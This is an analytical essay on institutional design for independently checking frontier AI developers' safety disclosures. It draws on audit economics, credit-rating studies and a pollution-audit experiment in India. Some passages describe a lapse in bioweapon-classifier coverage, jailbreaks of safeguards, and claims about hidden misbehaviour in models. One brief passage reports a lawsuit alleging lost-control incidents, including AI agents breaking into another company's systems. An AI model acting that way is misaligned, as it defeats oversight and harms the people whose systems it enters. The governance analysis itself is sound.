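# Institutional design for independent assessment of AI developers' safety disclosures

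## What AI developers disclose and who could check it

A few companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These frontier developers publish documents describing how dangerous their models could be and what they do about it, and some laws now require them to file such documents with a government. Outsiders have little else to go on, so an official deciding whether to intervene or an insurer pricing a policy starts from what the developer has written about itself. In an independent assessment, someone other than the developer checks the documents or the practices behind them. Designing institutions for this means deciding who does the checking, who sets the rules, what access the assessor gets and who pays.

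### Four kinds of safety disclosure

A safety framework is a standing policy in which a developer names the capabilities it regards as dangerous and states what safeguards it will apply to models that reach them. One example is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 has been in force since July 2026. The developer writes the framework and can rewrite it. The version history on Anthropic's website (2026) begins in September 2023 and includes a complete rewrite in February 2026, followed by three more versions by the end of May.

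Developers publish a system card when they release a model, giving the results of tests on it. According to gentic.news' *Anthropic's CB-2 Gap Shows Biorisk*, Anthropic concluded in its 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 had reached the company's threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons but not its threshold for novel ones. Anthropic applied protective measures for both.

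A risk report covers the whole company. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) assesses all the company's models, including those that only its own staff use, and rates each of four catastrophic risks by weighing the models' capabilities against the company's safeguards. It also distinguishes the risk that Anthropic's models add to the existing risk from other developers' models from the risk the world would face if every developer behaved as Anthropic does.

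An incident report describes something that went wrong. Some go to governments. California's SB 53 requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to set up a channel for reports of critical safety incidents, according to the summary of *California SB 53* (2025) in AGORA, a database of AI laws. Developers publish others voluntarily. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) contains case studies of people who misused its models between December 2025 and August 2026.

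### Why publication does not settle the matter

All of these documents are the developer's own account. They rarely give the exact conditions of a test, and readers cannot tell whether the developer softened a bad result or left it out. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that publishing more cannot solve this problem, because many of the relevant details are confidential for good reason and take expertise to interpret.

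Anthropic withheld some material from the public version of its February report, including an appendix that appears only as a redacted heading. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, reviewed the part on automated research and had access to far more than the public text. The additional material listed in METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* includes an internal review of the report, results of internal monitoring and a version with five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public one.

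A lack of expertise is a separate obstacle. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, reviewed the 186-page August 2026 successor and found many of its claims about hidden misbehaviour in models "hard to evaluate as an outsider". He follows these documents more or less for a living, unlike most of the people who rely on them.

The developer also gains from a favorable report. In February Anthropic concluded that its continued development of AI passes a cost-benefit test for society. The conclusion may be right, but the company would have lost a great deal by concluding otherwise.

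None of this implies that developers lie. After reading the August report, Thezvi thought somewhat better of Anthropic because it had revealed alarming things it had no duty to reveal. But his praise depended on the company not having silently left out the worst, which readers cannot check from the public text.

### The six roles in a checking system

Any system for checking safety disclosures involves six jobs. Somebody writes the reporting rule, which sets out what a disclosure must contain, when it is due and who receives it. The developer makes the disclosure, and an assessor examines it. Somebody accredits the assessor by vouching for its competence and independence. Somebody uses the finding to decide whether to release a model, buy a service or draft a law. Somebody enforces the rule against developers that break it.

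One body can do several of the six jobs. Under its own policy, Anthropic writes the rule, makes the disclosure and selects the external reviewers. Since April 2026, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, part of its governance structure, has been able to request an external review, and it must approve the choice of reviewers, according to Anthropic's version history. California divides the jobs among more bodies. The legislature wrote SB 53, the developers disclose, and the Attorney General enforces the law through civil penalties, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025). *Trust but Verify* (2026), by Ziosi, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and others, describes the idea behind the law as a split in which companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence for them,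 and government bodies verify their claims.

Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, list four qualities a government needs in order to receive or verify disclosures: the ability to keep sensitive information secure, technical competence, the resources and legal authority to act, and independence. They doubt that one agency must have all four, and suggest that a biosecurity agency, for instance, might be the better recipient for biological information.

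Combining roles in one organization reduces the need for scarce expertise, but it removes a check each time. A developer that writes its own rule can relax it when a model gets close to the limit. Developers may show as little as possible to a government agency that both assesses and enforces, since whatever the agency learns could end up in a lawsuit.

### Three tasks that go by the name of checking

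Checking a disclosure for completeness means comparing it with the reporting rule to see whether the framework covers every listed risk and arrived on time. An official can do this at a desk with only the document and the rule.

Checking whether the claims are true is much harder, because the company holds the evidence. The result also depends on how much the assessor has to take on trust, and Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance to show this. At the lowest level, which they regard as the peak of current practice, the assessor relies heavily on information from the company. An assessor could rule out material deception by the company only at the highest level, and they consider the top two levels not yet feasible.

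If an assessor confirms that a risk is, in Anthropic's phrase, "very low but not negligible", somebody still has to decide whether that is acceptable, given that the harm would fall on people who never bought the product. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors judge practices against the developer's stated policies, the applicable regulations and the industry's best practice. An assessor can mostly do this by comparison if a public body has set a standard in advance. Otherwise, the assessor ends up deciding how much danger society should bear, and technical skill doesn't give anyone a mandate to make that decision.

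### Independence and legitimacy

An assessor is independent when it can choose what to examine, reach a finding and publish it, and nobody with a stake in the result can punish it for doing so. Both developers and governments can threaten that independence, and safeguards against one do not protect against the other. A developer can end a contract, narrow access or block publication. A government can cut a budget, replace a director, revoke a licence or classify the finding. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, does not depend on developers' fees, but it answers to ministers. A private firm may have no obligations to ministers but depend on its client for next year's income. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free of both kinds of influence, but most of the safeguards they propose address influence from developers: compulsory disclosure of financial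 ties, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and cooling-off periods for staff who move between auditors and developers.

Contract details often determine how much an outside assessor depends on the developer. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November 2026 OpenAI agreed to give four outside organisations access to its internal models and systems. One of them, Apollo Research, published its terms, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may tell its readers so. These terms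 leave Apollo in control of its conclusions but give OpenAI some control over the evidence readers would use to judge them.

Besides independence, an assessor needs legitimacy, which means that those affected by its judgements accept its right to make them. Political scientists distinguish input legitimacy, which can come from who chose the body, throughput legitimacy, from how it works, and output legitimacy, from what it achieves. California's Attorney General has input legitimacy because voters elect him, but a private assessor has to rely on fair procedure and a record of finding real faults. Brundage and colleagues, for example, would let companies correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. A new assessor has no record yet, so in its early years it must rely mostly on procedure. How much legitimacy a body needs also depends on its task. More people would care who decides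 whether a given chance of an engineered epidemic is tolerable than who checks that a form is complete.

### One claim, followed through all six roles

A developer might claim that its safeguards stop a model from helping a novice make a biological weapon. Anthropic made a very similar claim in February 2026, when it said there was a very low, though not negligible, risk that individuals or small groups with limited resources would use its models to obtain known types of chemical or biological weapon. The main safeguard is a set of classifiers, programs that read a conversation as it happens and block dangerous answers. Anthropic described the supporting measures in 2025: more powerful classifiers that search afterwards for jailbreaks (tricks that get a request past the safeguards), rewards for outsiders who report jailbreaks, paid monitoring of online forums, and exemptions for users whom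 staff have vetted by hand.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and assess catastrophic risks, but Anthropic sets the thresholds that define the claim. In 2026 it changed the threshold for a related claim, about better-resourced attackers and novel weapons. The old wording covered AI that could "significantly help" such attackers, and the new wording covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may provide significant help to such attackers but holds that they do not meet the new threshold. The new wording may well describe the danger better, but Anthropic changed it when its own models were near the threshold.

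Anthropic published the claim in February and corrected it in August. The Next Web reported that, from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological classifiers had not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and they generated about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had screened these people, in many cases too loosely to stop even a novice with bad intentions. An internal setting had switched off both blocking and logging, so finding suspicious conversations later required going back to the raw transcripts. Anthropic eventually ran one of its models over everything the contractors had typed and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Its own teams had produced 757 of these, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate safety tests. Staff read the 62, along with 30 of the test transcripts, and found no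 clearly concerning misuse.

Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased the actual danger, but it still raised its rating for February from very low to low. It wrote that it now thinks other, similar faults are more likely to exist. Its assessors in February had never considered the contractor platforms as a place where the safeguards could fail, and nothing suggests that they were dishonest.

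Only an assessor with access to the company's systems could have found out which traffic bypassed the classifiers. A completeness check would probably have passed the February report, which contained a threat model, a list of safeguards and a rating. An expert who attacked the public product would have tested whether the classifiers recognise a dangerous request, but learned nothing about traffic that never reached them. The Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to request an external review when the August report appeared. Anthropic did have Mythos 5, one of its own models, review the draft with access to internal messages, documents and code. It published the model's criticisms and called them fair. Most companies would not publish that much, but a reviewer that the developer built and runs is not independent of the developer.

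Accreditation for this work would have to test whether assessors know enough biology and can keep secrets. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that skilled attackers can make a dangerous task look like ordinary research, which makes the biology difficult. Secrecy matters because an assessor who learns how to defeat the safeguards could leak that knowledge. Kolt and colleagues ask for outside experts with both qualities. Under Anthropic's policy, the closest thing to accreditation is that the trust approves the reviewers the company selects.

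Developers, government agencies and insurers want different things from a safety finding. Anthropic has to decide what to release, and it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because it was concerned about dual-use requests. A biosecurity agency would want to know whether the safeguards hold against a determined person, and an insurer would want the probability that they do.

The enforcer depends on everyone earlier in the process. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, showed he was willing to act in November 2026, when he sued OpenAI over what he called 80 incidents of lost control, including a break-in by OpenAI's agents at the AI company Hugging Face, ITPro reported. In the biological case, an enforcer had no published fact to act on until Anthropic itself disclosed the fault, fifteen months after the fault began.

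### From voluntary commitments to mandatory audits

In 2023 leading developers promised the US government that they would report their systems' capabilities and limitations, as Kolt and colleagues recount. That year President Biden also ordered developers to report safety tests of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but his successor revoked the order. The companies' own safety frameworks outlasted the order. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union built on those frameworks, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, June 2025) advised the state to pair clear disclosure standards with independent verification of safety claims, and noted that Illinois and New York were considering bills with annual third-party audits. In 2026 state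 lawmakers enacted mandatory audits. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an article by the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, credits three states with the groundwork.

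## The economic theory of paid assessors

A law that makes audits compulsory must also settle who picks the auditor and who pays. In corporate accounting, the audited company pays. AI assessors are funded by a mix of philanthropy and payments from developers, according to Brundage and colleagues. Economists have studied this problem since the early 1980s, first for accountants and later for credit rating agencies. Much of their work applies to AI, but some of the more reassuring results assume that an assessor has many clients, whereas only a few companies train frontier models.

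### When an assessor reports a flaw

Suppose an assessor finds a flaw that the developer would rather keep quiet. If the assessor reports it, the developer may hire someone else next year. If it stays silent, it keeps the client but runs the risk that the flaw comes to light later, through an accident, a leak or someone else's tests. An assessor that weighs only money will report the flaw if

p × L ≥ Δq × V

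On the left, p is the chance that a hidden flaw later comes to light, and L is what the assessor loses if it does. On the right, Δq is how much an unfavorable report lowers the assessor's chance of keeping the client, and V is the present value of that client's future fees, net of costs.

Suppose an assessor earns a margin of $2 million a year from one developer and values next year's money at 0.9 of this year's. Its future margins are worth $2 million × (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + …) = $18 million. If a bad report lowers the chance of keeping the client by 50 percentage points, reporting honestly costs the assessor $9 million on average. With a 5% chance of exposure, the loss from exposure, L, must reach $180 million, or 90 times the yearly margin, before silence is no longer profitable. With a 1% chance, L must reach $900 million.

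An assessor can usually shade a finding without lying, by choosing an easier test or by writing that a safeguard "could be strengthened" when it failed. Brundage and colleagues note that the bias towards the client can be unconscious. They also describe how the problem can arise without fees. Developers take part in evaluations voluntarily, so an assessor needs their goodwill to get access to the next model. For a nonprofit funded by grants, V is the value of that access.

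DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor independence, 'low balling,' and disclosure regulation*, argued that competition for contracts does not drive V to zero, and Simunic and Stein (1986), in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*, set out her reasoning. An auditor's costs fall as it gets to know a client, so rival bidders offer the first year below cost and expect to earn the money back later. The winner makes only a normal return over the whole relationship, but after the below-cost first year it has a lot to lose if the client leaves.

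DeAngelo answered that an auditor also has other clients, who may also leave if a cover-up comes out. Their future fees therefore work like a bond that the auditor forfeits for cheating. Large firms have more at stake, so they should be more independent. In the example, if exposure would drive away all the assessor's other clients and each is worth the same V, V cancels out of the condition and the assessor needs at least Δq ÷ p other clients, which is ten. An accounting firm can easily have ten clients of similar size, but an assessor of frontier developers would have trouble finding that many.

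Simunic and Stein called the argument mechanistic and pointed out that nobody had shown that auditors' costs fall with experience of a client. Later evidence was more favorable to auditors than the condition alone would suggest. *Does Size Matter?* (2000) examined companies in financial difficulty and found that auditors were more likely to warn that a company might not survive when it was a large client. The study attributes this to auditors protecting their reputations, which is consistent with the condition because the collapse of a large client raises L along with V. But companies go bankrupt every year, and each bankruptcy prompts questions about the last audit, whereas few events would test an AI safety finding in the same way.

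### What each remedy changes

Random assignment makes Δq zero, because a bad report has no effect on whether an assessor picked by lottery gets the next job. The assessor then loses no future work by reporting honestly, so any positive chance of a penalty is enough to make honesty the better choice. An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat used random assignment as part of a package of reforms. A lottery leaves some ties in place. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, mention assessors who hold shares in an AI company or later take a job there. People with the right skills often come from those companies, and for an assessor who might later work at one, V includes a future salary.

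Checks by a second assessor raise p. Suppose a second team re-examines one assessment in five and finds a hidden flaw 90% of the time. The chance of exposure rises from 5% to about 22%, and the loss needed to keep the first assessor honest falls from $180 million to about $41 million. These figures depend on the second team having nothing to gain from the developer and being able to find the flaws that the first team saw.

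Rotation, which Koivula and Tlaie also propose, shrinks V. An assessor that must leave after five more years has only $7.4 million at stake with the client, so the required loss drops to $74 million. With the spot checks as well, it drops to about $17 million. However, each new assessor has to learn the company's systems from the beginning.

Liability and the loss of a licence raise L, but only up to what an assessor has to lose. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that METR had between 21 and 50 staff and Apollo Research between 15 and 20. No court could collect $180 million from an organisation of that size. An assessor that loses its licence loses all its future fees. For a firm with five clients like the one in the example, those fees would be $90 million, half of what the condition requires.

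Heavy liability can also make reports less useful. Arruñada (2000), in *Audit Quality*, distinguishes hard information, which an auditor could prove in court, from soft information, which the auditor can observe but not prove. Under very strict rules, auditors fall back on hard information because only that would help their defence, and Arruñada calls the result a "defensive audit". He thinks overly strict rules are a worse mistake than lax ones, because the market can partly correct lax rules by rewarding auditors with good reputations, while strict rules force every auditor to leave out soft information. In AI safety, soft information may be the most valuable part of a report. For instance, a judgement that a safety team is overruled too often would be hard to prove but very useful.

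Pooled funding separates an assessor's fee from its findings. Koivula and Tlaie want developers to pay into a common fund run by an independent nonprofit, which would choose and pay the assessors. They suggest a levy of 0.05% of each company's capital spending on general-purpose AI, which at 2025 levels meant roughly $10 million to $50 million per leading company. Who chooses the assessor matters more than who pays, because Δq does not change if the money comes from a fund but the developer still picks the assessor. And if developers dominate the fund's board, an assessor that offends one of them may get less work from the fund. Koivula and Tlaie want the nonprofit to take advice from both industry and civil society. They also propose penalties for companies that retaliate and a protected channel for reporting interference.

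Brundage and colleagues list other possible payers, including business customers in high-stakes sectors and insurers, who lose money when they misjudge a risk. They do not yet recommend a payment model because there is so little evidence on how the alternatives perform.

### Shopping for a clean report

A developer can get a misleading report even when every assessor is honest. Suppose each assessor misses a given flaw 10% of the time, independently of the others, and the developer publishes only the most favorable report. The chance that at least one report omits the flaw is 10% with one assessor, 19% with two, 41% (1 − 0.9⁵) with five, and 65% with ten.

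Readers who see only the published report cannot tell how many attempts came before it. Suppose a reader initially thinks a flaw is as likely as not, and assessors never raise false alarms. A clean report lowers the chance of a flaw to 9% if the developer asked one assessor, but only to 29% if the developer was prepared to try five and publish the best result.

Skreta and Veldkamp (2009), in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, modelled this for credit ratings. In their model, each agency gives an unbiased estimate, but the seller of an asset discloses only the most favourable one, so the ratings investors see are too high on average. They quote Tom McGuire, a former chief of Moody's, who said that banks that disagreed with the agency either adjusted the numbers or went to a competitor. They argue that the bias took decades to show because agencies agree about simple assets, which leaves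 sellers nothing to shop for, and disagree only about complex ones. Frontier models resemble the complex assets, since Brundage and colleagues found that assessors' threat models and scoring rules differ so much that comparing their results can be meaningless.

If all five assessors instead use the same tests and miss the same flaws, the developer gains nothing by trying more than one, and the chance of a clean report stays at 10%. An intermediate case is more realistic. Suppose 5% of flaws are invisible to every current method and the remaining misses are independent, so that each assessor still misses 10% overall. Five attempts then give the developer a 27.5% chance of at least one clean report.

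If developers must disclose every engagement and its result, extra assessors benefit the public. When readers see all five reports and assessors miss flaws independently, a flaw escapes only if all five miss it, which happens once in 100,000 cases. In the intermediate case, this happens about once in 20, because the assessors share a blind spot and adding assessors doesn't remove it. For second opinions to be useful, a regulator therefore needs assessors with different methods, and a disclosure duty that stops developers from exploiting those differences. The duty has to begin before a contract is signed. Otherwise, a developer can sound out several assessors informally and sign with the most lenient one.

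Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2009), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, recommend a similar duty, with the agency paid before it proposes a rating. An agency that has already been paid has less reason to please the issuer, and the issuer can no longer suppress a bad rating. They also find that agencies inflate ratings more when more investors take them at face value. This is worrying for AI, because very few of the people who rely on a safety finding could check it.

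If the readers of a report commissioned it, the developer would have no part in choosing the assessor. Skreta and Veldkamp find that having investors order ratings reduces the bias but could make the market for information collapse. An insurer might similarly hesitate to pay for an assessment that its competitors can read for free.

### Dividing the work between state and assessors

Every remedy above needs somebody, usually the state, to run the lottery, order the second checks or revoke the licence. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) summarises a model of this from political science, the regulator-intermediary-target model of Kenneth Abbott, David Levi-Faur and Duncan Snidal, in which a regulator tries to influence firms through a third party. This intermediary can be a company, a campaign group or another public agency. Regulators use intermediaries because intermediaries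 have skills or staff that regulators lack and can report on how well the rules work. For AI disclosures, the rule-setting body is the regulator, the assessor is the intermediary and the developer is the target.

The model highlights the relationship between regulator and assessor, which the incentive condition leaves out. An assessor hired by the developer under a private contract may have no obligations to the regulator, not even to share the report. Brundage and colleagues observe that regulators rarely get to see the terms of such contracts.

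Hadfield and Clark's own proposal, first made in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), makes that link much stronger. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar, and Jack Clark works at Anthropic, which would be among the regulated companies. Under the proposal, the government sets a target outcome, either as a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or as a principle. It then licenses several private regulators that can show that their methods achieve the outcome. Every company in the sector must hire one of these regulators and may switch to another. The government audits the regulators and can suspend or revoke their licences. California's SB 813 and the federal FRONTIER Act include a similar idea, independent verification organizations, which are assessors that a government body designates or licenses.

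Regulatory markets are meant to solve two problems. Governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI and, Hadfield and Clark argue, will not develop the necessary tools themselves. Industry has the skill but no public mandate. Under the scheme, elected governments would choose the goals, and private regulators would compete to find the cheapest way of meeting them. These regulators are supposed to compete only on cost and convenience, because their licence fixes the quality of regulation they must provide.

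Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, start from what governments already do. They compared nine auditing regimes for high-risk industries, mostly in the United States, and derived three steps for deciding who should audit:

1. Establish how critical the audit is. It is critical when the risks are uncertain, outsiders could suffer serious harm, checking the company's claims is expensive, or the information is sensitive.
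2. Ask who has the staff, expertise and access to do the work efficiently, or could build them up. A large volume of audits favours private firms.
3. Choose the type of auditor that fits, from a public body, a firm that the state appoints, a firm that the company selects, or the company's own staff.

Public bodies do much of the auditing in aviation and in the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. Private firms do most of it for radio devices and company accounts, where the potential harm is smaller and there are many more audits. For AI, Stein and colleagues would have public bodies take part directly when tests for critical risks need access to a model's inner workings. Private firms under public oversight could audit governance and security and run tests that need only a model's inputs and outputs.

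The account of the auditor types fits the incentive condition well. A firm that the company selects has reason to be lenient so that it is selected again, whereas a firm that the state appoints has reason to do good work. For the state-appointed firm, Δq can even be negative, because finding a real flaw improves its prospects. However, it may then report trivial or doubtful flaws to look diligent.

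Stein and colleagues acknowledge that their study describes how existing regimes divide the work but does not measure whether those regimes are effective. Aviation may have a strong public auditor because the risk demands one, or because of how the industry and its politics developed. Stein and colleagues also estimate that a public body in a jurisdiction as large as the US or the EU might need hundreds of employees for AI auditing. According to Brundage and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute reports having over 100 technical staff.

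### Better methods or more leniency

Hadfield and Clark expect competition to produce better methods of regulation, since a private regulator that finds a cheaper way to meet the government's goal wins customers. But Skreta and Veldkamp, who model credit ratings, find that more competition worsens the bias from ratings shopping. In Bolton and colleagues' credit rating model, shopping also makes two agencies serve investors less well than one would with the same rating policy.

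Competition among assessors can make assessments more efficient or less thorough, depending on whether the government can measure their quality. If it can, an assessor that does careless work loses its licence, so assessors can compete only by doing the same job for less money. If it cannot, it has no way to tell whether an assessor charges less because it has a better method or because it checks less carefully, and developers would have no reason to care which.

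Hadfield and Clark accept that private regulators might help their customers cheat, and that the model fails if the government does not supervise these regulators properly. They cite the credit rating agencies, which had no formal oversight before the 2008 crisis, and the US aviation regulator's underfunded supervision of Boeing before the two 737 MAX crashes. But they think supervision would be easier under their model, because a government would watch perhaps five or ten private regulators instead of, say, 1,000 companies. They also expect competitors to report each other's cheating.

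The arithmetic is much less favourable for frontier AI, because there are so few developers that a government would have about as many assessors to supervise as developers. Hadfield and Clark themselves warn that a market with two or three target companies may not support competing regulators. They hope a worldwide market would make room for more, but there are few frontier developers worldwide as well. Stein and colleagues' second step supports a similar conclusion, since a public body can handle a small number of audits itself.

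The rarity of catastrophes is a harder problem. Self-driving cars crash often enough for a regulator to compare accident rates. If five frontier developers each had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year because their assessor was careless, the chance of ten years without one would be 0.99⁵⁰, or 61%. With a good assessor and a risk of 0.1%, it would be 95%. A decade without a catastrophe is therefore only weak evidence that the assessor is good. To rule out the 1% risk with the usual 95% confidence, the government would need about 300 developer-years without a catastrophe, which is 60 years for five developers. If it relied on this record, it would learn that an assessor was careless only after a catastrophe.

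Hadfield and Clark's own example shows how the plan changes under this pressure. They describe licensed firms that try to get a model to help with biological weapons. An expert group would define "high confidence" that the model is not vulnerable and decide whether a firm's work justifies it. In practice the experts would be judging methods, though Hadfield and Clark still call this a focus on outcomes. The government would also need much of the technical skill that the scheme was supposed to make unnecessary.

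A government can test assessors instead of waiting to see how their assessments turn out. Hadfield and Clark suggest that governments attack the systems that a private regulator has approved, or audit random samples of its customers' transactions. A government could also give every licensed assessor a model with a planted weakness and count how many assessors find it. This would measure the assessors' skill, but it would measure their honesty only if they could not tell the test from work for a paying client.

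Competition seems most likely to improve methods if assessors compete on such tests for a place in a pool, and a lottery or public body then assigns them to developers. The theory gives more reason to expect leniency if developers choose among licensed assessors whose quality the government cannot measure. The size of the effect in practice cannot be derived from these models and would have to be measured.

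### Who captures the rule-setting body

All of these schemes rely on the body that writes the rules and licenses the assessors, and that body has its own reasons to favour the companies. Regulators depend on companies for information and often share professional circles with them, and companies lobby and fund campaigns. Hadfield and Clark list these as routes to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. A private regulator that sits between the government and the companies can also lobby for easier licensing terms.

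Industry can influence assessments even earlier, when committees write the technical standards. Most members of the International Organization for Standardization's committees are experts employed by the affected companies. Small firms and public-interest groups can seldom afford to send someone full-time. Hadfield and Clark cite a study that found industry groups submitted 60 to 65% of the responses to the US accounting standards board's drafts and discussion papers. Even a fully independent assessor could do little good if the standard it applies requires very little.

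The government can capture the body too. If ministers control licences and appointments, the incentive condition applies with the government as the client. A government that wants its AI companies to grow quickly can drop assessors who report serious flaws, and a government in a dispute with a company can drop assessors who find none. Random assignment does not prevent this if ministers choose the pool. Hadfield and Clark see a related risk that, after an accident, legislators under public pressure may start dictating methods to the private regulators.

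Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an assessor's accreditation, while the government would give final approval to the nonprofit's standards. The government could then block a standard, but it could not withdraw an assessor's accreditation over an unwelcome report. The nonprofit would still need people who understand frontier models, and many of those people work for the developers.

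## Experiments and statistical studies of auditors

Researchers have measured how much auditors favour their clients in several fields, including factory pollution, corporate bonds, car testing and supply chains. Only one of the main studies is a randomised experiment. The others compare auditors who already worked under different arrangements, so other factors may explain part of their results.

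### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, has required yearly environmental audits of its more polluting factories since 1996. The factory hires and pays the auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the factory's waste water and smoke, and files the results with the state's pollution regulator. The scheme has always had several of the safeguards that reformers propose for AI. The regulator certifies audit teams and recertifies them every two years. An audit firm may audit the same plant for at most three years in a row and can lose its certificate for inaccurate reports.

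These safeguards did not produce honest reports. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one at a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were probably inventing readings. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues sent engineers to repeat the measurements. The auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, while the engineers found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

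Working with the regulator, Duflo and colleagues took the 473 plants in two industrial regions that were subject to the scheme and put a random half of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010. The new rules had four parts:

1. The researchers chose each plant's auditor by lottery, and the plant had to accept the result.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
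3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the least accurate quarter earned 35,000 and the rest earned 40,000.

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, from 29% of readings to about 5%. Auditors still shaded some readings, reporting 39% of particle readings just under the limit, where the engineers found 14%. Several audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once (15 out of 34 in the second year), and the same firm reported more violations at plants under the new rules than at its other plants. The result therefore can't be explained by honest firms volunteering for the new scheme, although the comparison within firms is less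 precise after adjusting for the plants' actual pollution.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group increase the overall estimate, and capping the top 1% of readings lowers it to 0.11.

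The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because only the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator, cleaned up. Closure warnings and orders to cut off utilities made up less than 10% of the regulator's responses when it found a plant polluting at up to 1.5 times the limit, but more than 70% when it found one above ten times the limit.

Duflo and colleagues tested the first three parts together because the sample was too small to test each one separately. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a central fund would work without a lottery, or a lottery without repeat measurements. Duflo and colleagues expect the parts to depend on each other. If plants could still choose their auditor, they would look for a lenient one even if a fund paid the fee. If nobody repeated the measurements, a plant could bribe the auditor assigned to it by the lottery.

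The evidence on two of the parts is weaker. Reported pollution at the plants under the new rules rose by 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began. This suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but the bonus was not randomised, and something else may have changed at the same time. Auditors whose work the engineers had recently repeated also became more accurate at plants under the old rules. Higher pay alone would probably have done little. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires in which higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

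The package cost about $1,300 per plant, and a tentative estimate puts the benefits at $7,300. It ran for only two years, and over a longer period the engineers might have colluded with the auditors. It also did not address plants that filed no audit. Roughly three in ten plants failed to file in a given year under either set of rules, even though they could be closed for it.

### Who pays the assessor

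Most evidence on the effect of who pays, apart from other factors, comes from credit ratings. Standard and Poor's charged investors for its bond ratings until July 1974, when it began charging the companies that issued the bonds, as Moody's had done for four years. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. Standard and Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's before the switch, but the gap disappeared afterwards.

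The average rise in ratings was about a fifth of a rating category, worth roughly $51,000 a year in interest to an issuer at 1974 prices. Ratings rose only for bonds that probably brought in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. Using Moody's as the benchmark rules out a general change in the bond market as the cause, but the study still depends on one switch by one agency.

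Issuer-paid agencies' higher ratings could reflect better information. Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, argues that a contract with the issuer should give an agency more confidential information. Bonsall found that after the switch to issuer payment, issuer-paid agencies became more accurate and timely at predicting defaults relative to investor-paid agencies. If better information explains the higher ratings, a reform that removes the commercial tie between assessor and client may also reduce the information the assessor gets.

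Later defaults can help show whether higher ratings reflect bias or better information. Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, found that companies with longer relationships with a rating agency had higher ratings but did not default less often. Investors seem to have noticed, because they demanded a discount on those companies' bonds. Griffin and Tang (2011), cited by Duflo and colleagues, compared two teams inside one agency that judged the same kind of complex debt. The internal surveillance team was more accurate than the business-oriented ratings team, and the gap between their judgments predicted later downgrades.

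Other studies find little effect of payment. Covitz, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, tested about 2,000 rating changes at Moody's and Standard and Poor's for signs that agencies were protecting paying clients, and concluded that such conflicts of interest had no important influence. Qin and Zhou, in *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?*, compared three issuer-paid agencies with Egan-Jones, which charges investors. Among the issuer-paid agencies, Standard and Poor's was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was less strict and no more accurate. Differences among agencies with the same payment model mattered at least as much as the model itself.

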